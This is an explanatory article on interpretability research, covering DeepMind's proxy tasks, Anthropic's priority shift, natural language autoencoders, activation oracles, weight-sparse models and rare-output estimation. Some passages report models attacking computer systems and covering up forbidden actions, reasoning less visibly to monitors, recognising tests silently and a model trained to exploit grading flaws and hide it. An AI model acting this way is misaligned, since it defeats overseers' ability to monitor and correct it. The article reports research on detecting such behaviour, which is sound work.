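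The team also thought it had measured progress badly. For much of 2024, it tried to lower the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders for a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could say how useful a smaller, non-zero error was. The team learned more from practical tasks, such as its test on harmful prompts. It still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends collecting examples of it instead.

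Nanda and colleagues want each project to have a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. One such task is to find a hidden aim that other researchers have trained into a model. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and using more complicated methods only when these fail. They suggest exploring for no more than about two weeks before looking for a proxy task that can confirm the findings.

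The post lists among the field's successes that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out, so it is not an argument against automation itself. It describes reverse engineering as one bet among several and calls for evidence that it helps with real tasks, but it does not say that complete explanation is impossible. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, gave a gloomier summary, saying that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead".

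In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo argued that people who choose projects for their expected impact within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, especially before developing them. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from smaller steps, and that many people believe such steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI. The disagreement is partly about how much time researchers have. Ngo's argument is strongest if they have decades, while the DeepMind team gives particular weight to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive within two to five years.

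*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging the field's tools by whether they improve a chosen downstream metric. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could get a perfect benchmark score and still miss real deception. They recommend checking regularly whether the task still represents the larger goal. But simulation and fuzzing scores are also proxies, and they are further from any practical use.

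### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best known advocate of complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

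One argument for automating the search is that developers may be losing their simplest way to monitor a model. They now read its output and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer). Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors will have to read the model's activations if more of the reasoning happens only there.

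Lindsey's other main reason is that models have already caused incidents that need investigating. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision. They need to explain one event within days or weeks, and descriptions of every neuron would be useful only if they made that explanation quicker to find.

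In its announcement, DeepMind's team listed reading the chain of thought among the things to try first. In its own announcement a year later, Anthropic gave the decline of that method as one reason for looking inside models. That decline makes interpretability more urgent, but it doesn't favour describing units one at a time, because monitoring a model requires knowing what it is representing now, not what each of its parts usually does.

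### Putting activations into words

One alternative to describing units is to translate the whole pattern of activity at a token into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the subject model:

1. The verbaliser receives the residual stream from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
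2. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to reproduce the original vector.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The method is an autoencoder, like an SAE, but with a text in the middle instead of a list of feature activations. The researchers measure how much of the vector survives by

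fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the result is 0.7. The systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the text to make sense, so the two models could have developed a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, changing the order of their points or translating them into French. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

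The verbaliser's texts have been useful in real investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

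Researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. For each conversation, they obtained texts for 50 randomly chosen tokens and counted the conversation if any text mentioned a test. This happened in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4%, and both sessions counted were about designing evaluations. As expected, the measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. The measure is useful for comparisons, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

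In the most demanding experiment, an agent had to find out what was wrong with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading and hide that it did so. Agents that could use the verbaliser identified the cause even without access to the training data. Learned features from an SAE didn't reliably help, because their separate labels revealed individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

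The main weakness is that the verbaliser makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage never mentioned. Its claims about general themes were right more often than its claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Researchers can check its claims about the text, but they have no direct way to check its claims about the model's beliefs. The verbaliser is also a large network that might infer things the activation doesn't contain.

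A verbaliser's texts don't explain how the model computed anything. In one test, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that the model had already worked out the answer itself. To confirm this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph made of learned features, in which a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". They recommend using the texts to suggest a hypothesis, then testing it with slower methods.

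The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for conversations much longer than this, and agents often produce longer records.

Activation oracles, an earlier version of the idea, answer questions instead of writing summaries, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained these oracles on varied tasks. The oracles worked in settings unlike their training and did at least as well as the best existing methods on auditing tests.

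The wording of a question can bias an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Oracles can also miss information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles given further training.

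Oracles don't normally indicate how sure they are. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested five ways to estimate this, using models trained to know a secret word that never appears in their output. Having the oracle score every word on a list of possible answers worked best. This method was more accurate for all four oracles and was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. But someone has to write the list in advance, so the method has the same limitation as Network Dissection.

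### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers could also train models that are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

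Software then removed as many units as possible while keeping the model's performance on a simple task. In one task, the model had to close quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguished single from double. A later attention head used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. A person can follow every step, including the connections. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

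The main obstacle is computation, since these sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of the same ability. DeepMind's team wrote in its December 2025 post that it saw no sign that such techniques would become efficient enough for the most advanced models. Studying a sparse model also explains only that model. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but someone investigating a deployed model still has to work with its dense weights.

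### Explanations that nobody has to read

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center question whether people need to understand the explanation of a network at all. They want a mathematical account of why the network behaves as it does, which a program could use to estimate the chance of a harmful output. The account could be as long and complicated as the network itself. This avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about size, because nobody has to remember the whole account.

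A strict proof would be ideal but is usually infeasible for a large network. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed a weaker kind of argument, which treats quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Suppose a model gives a dangerous command only when three conditions hold, each on one input in 1,000. If the conditions are unrelated, the estimate is one in a billion. If examining the weights reveals that two of them always occur together, the estimate rises to one in a million. Ten million random tests would almost certainly produce no dangerous commands in the first case and about ten in the second. An explanation, in this sense, is a collection of such connections, and it is useful because it improves estimates of events that are too rare to test for.

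Wu and Hilton tested methods for this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), estimating how often small transformers would produce particular tokens too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. One method searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected the estimate for having searched. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, which is closer to the Center's long-term aim. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and the search was the better of the two.

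A search can't help when the dangerous input is too hard to find, for instance because it contains a secret password. The experiments also covered only small models. And a program can estimate the probability of a harmful output only if someone has defined "harmful" precisely, which is easy when the harmful output is a particular token but much harder when it is something like deceiving a user.
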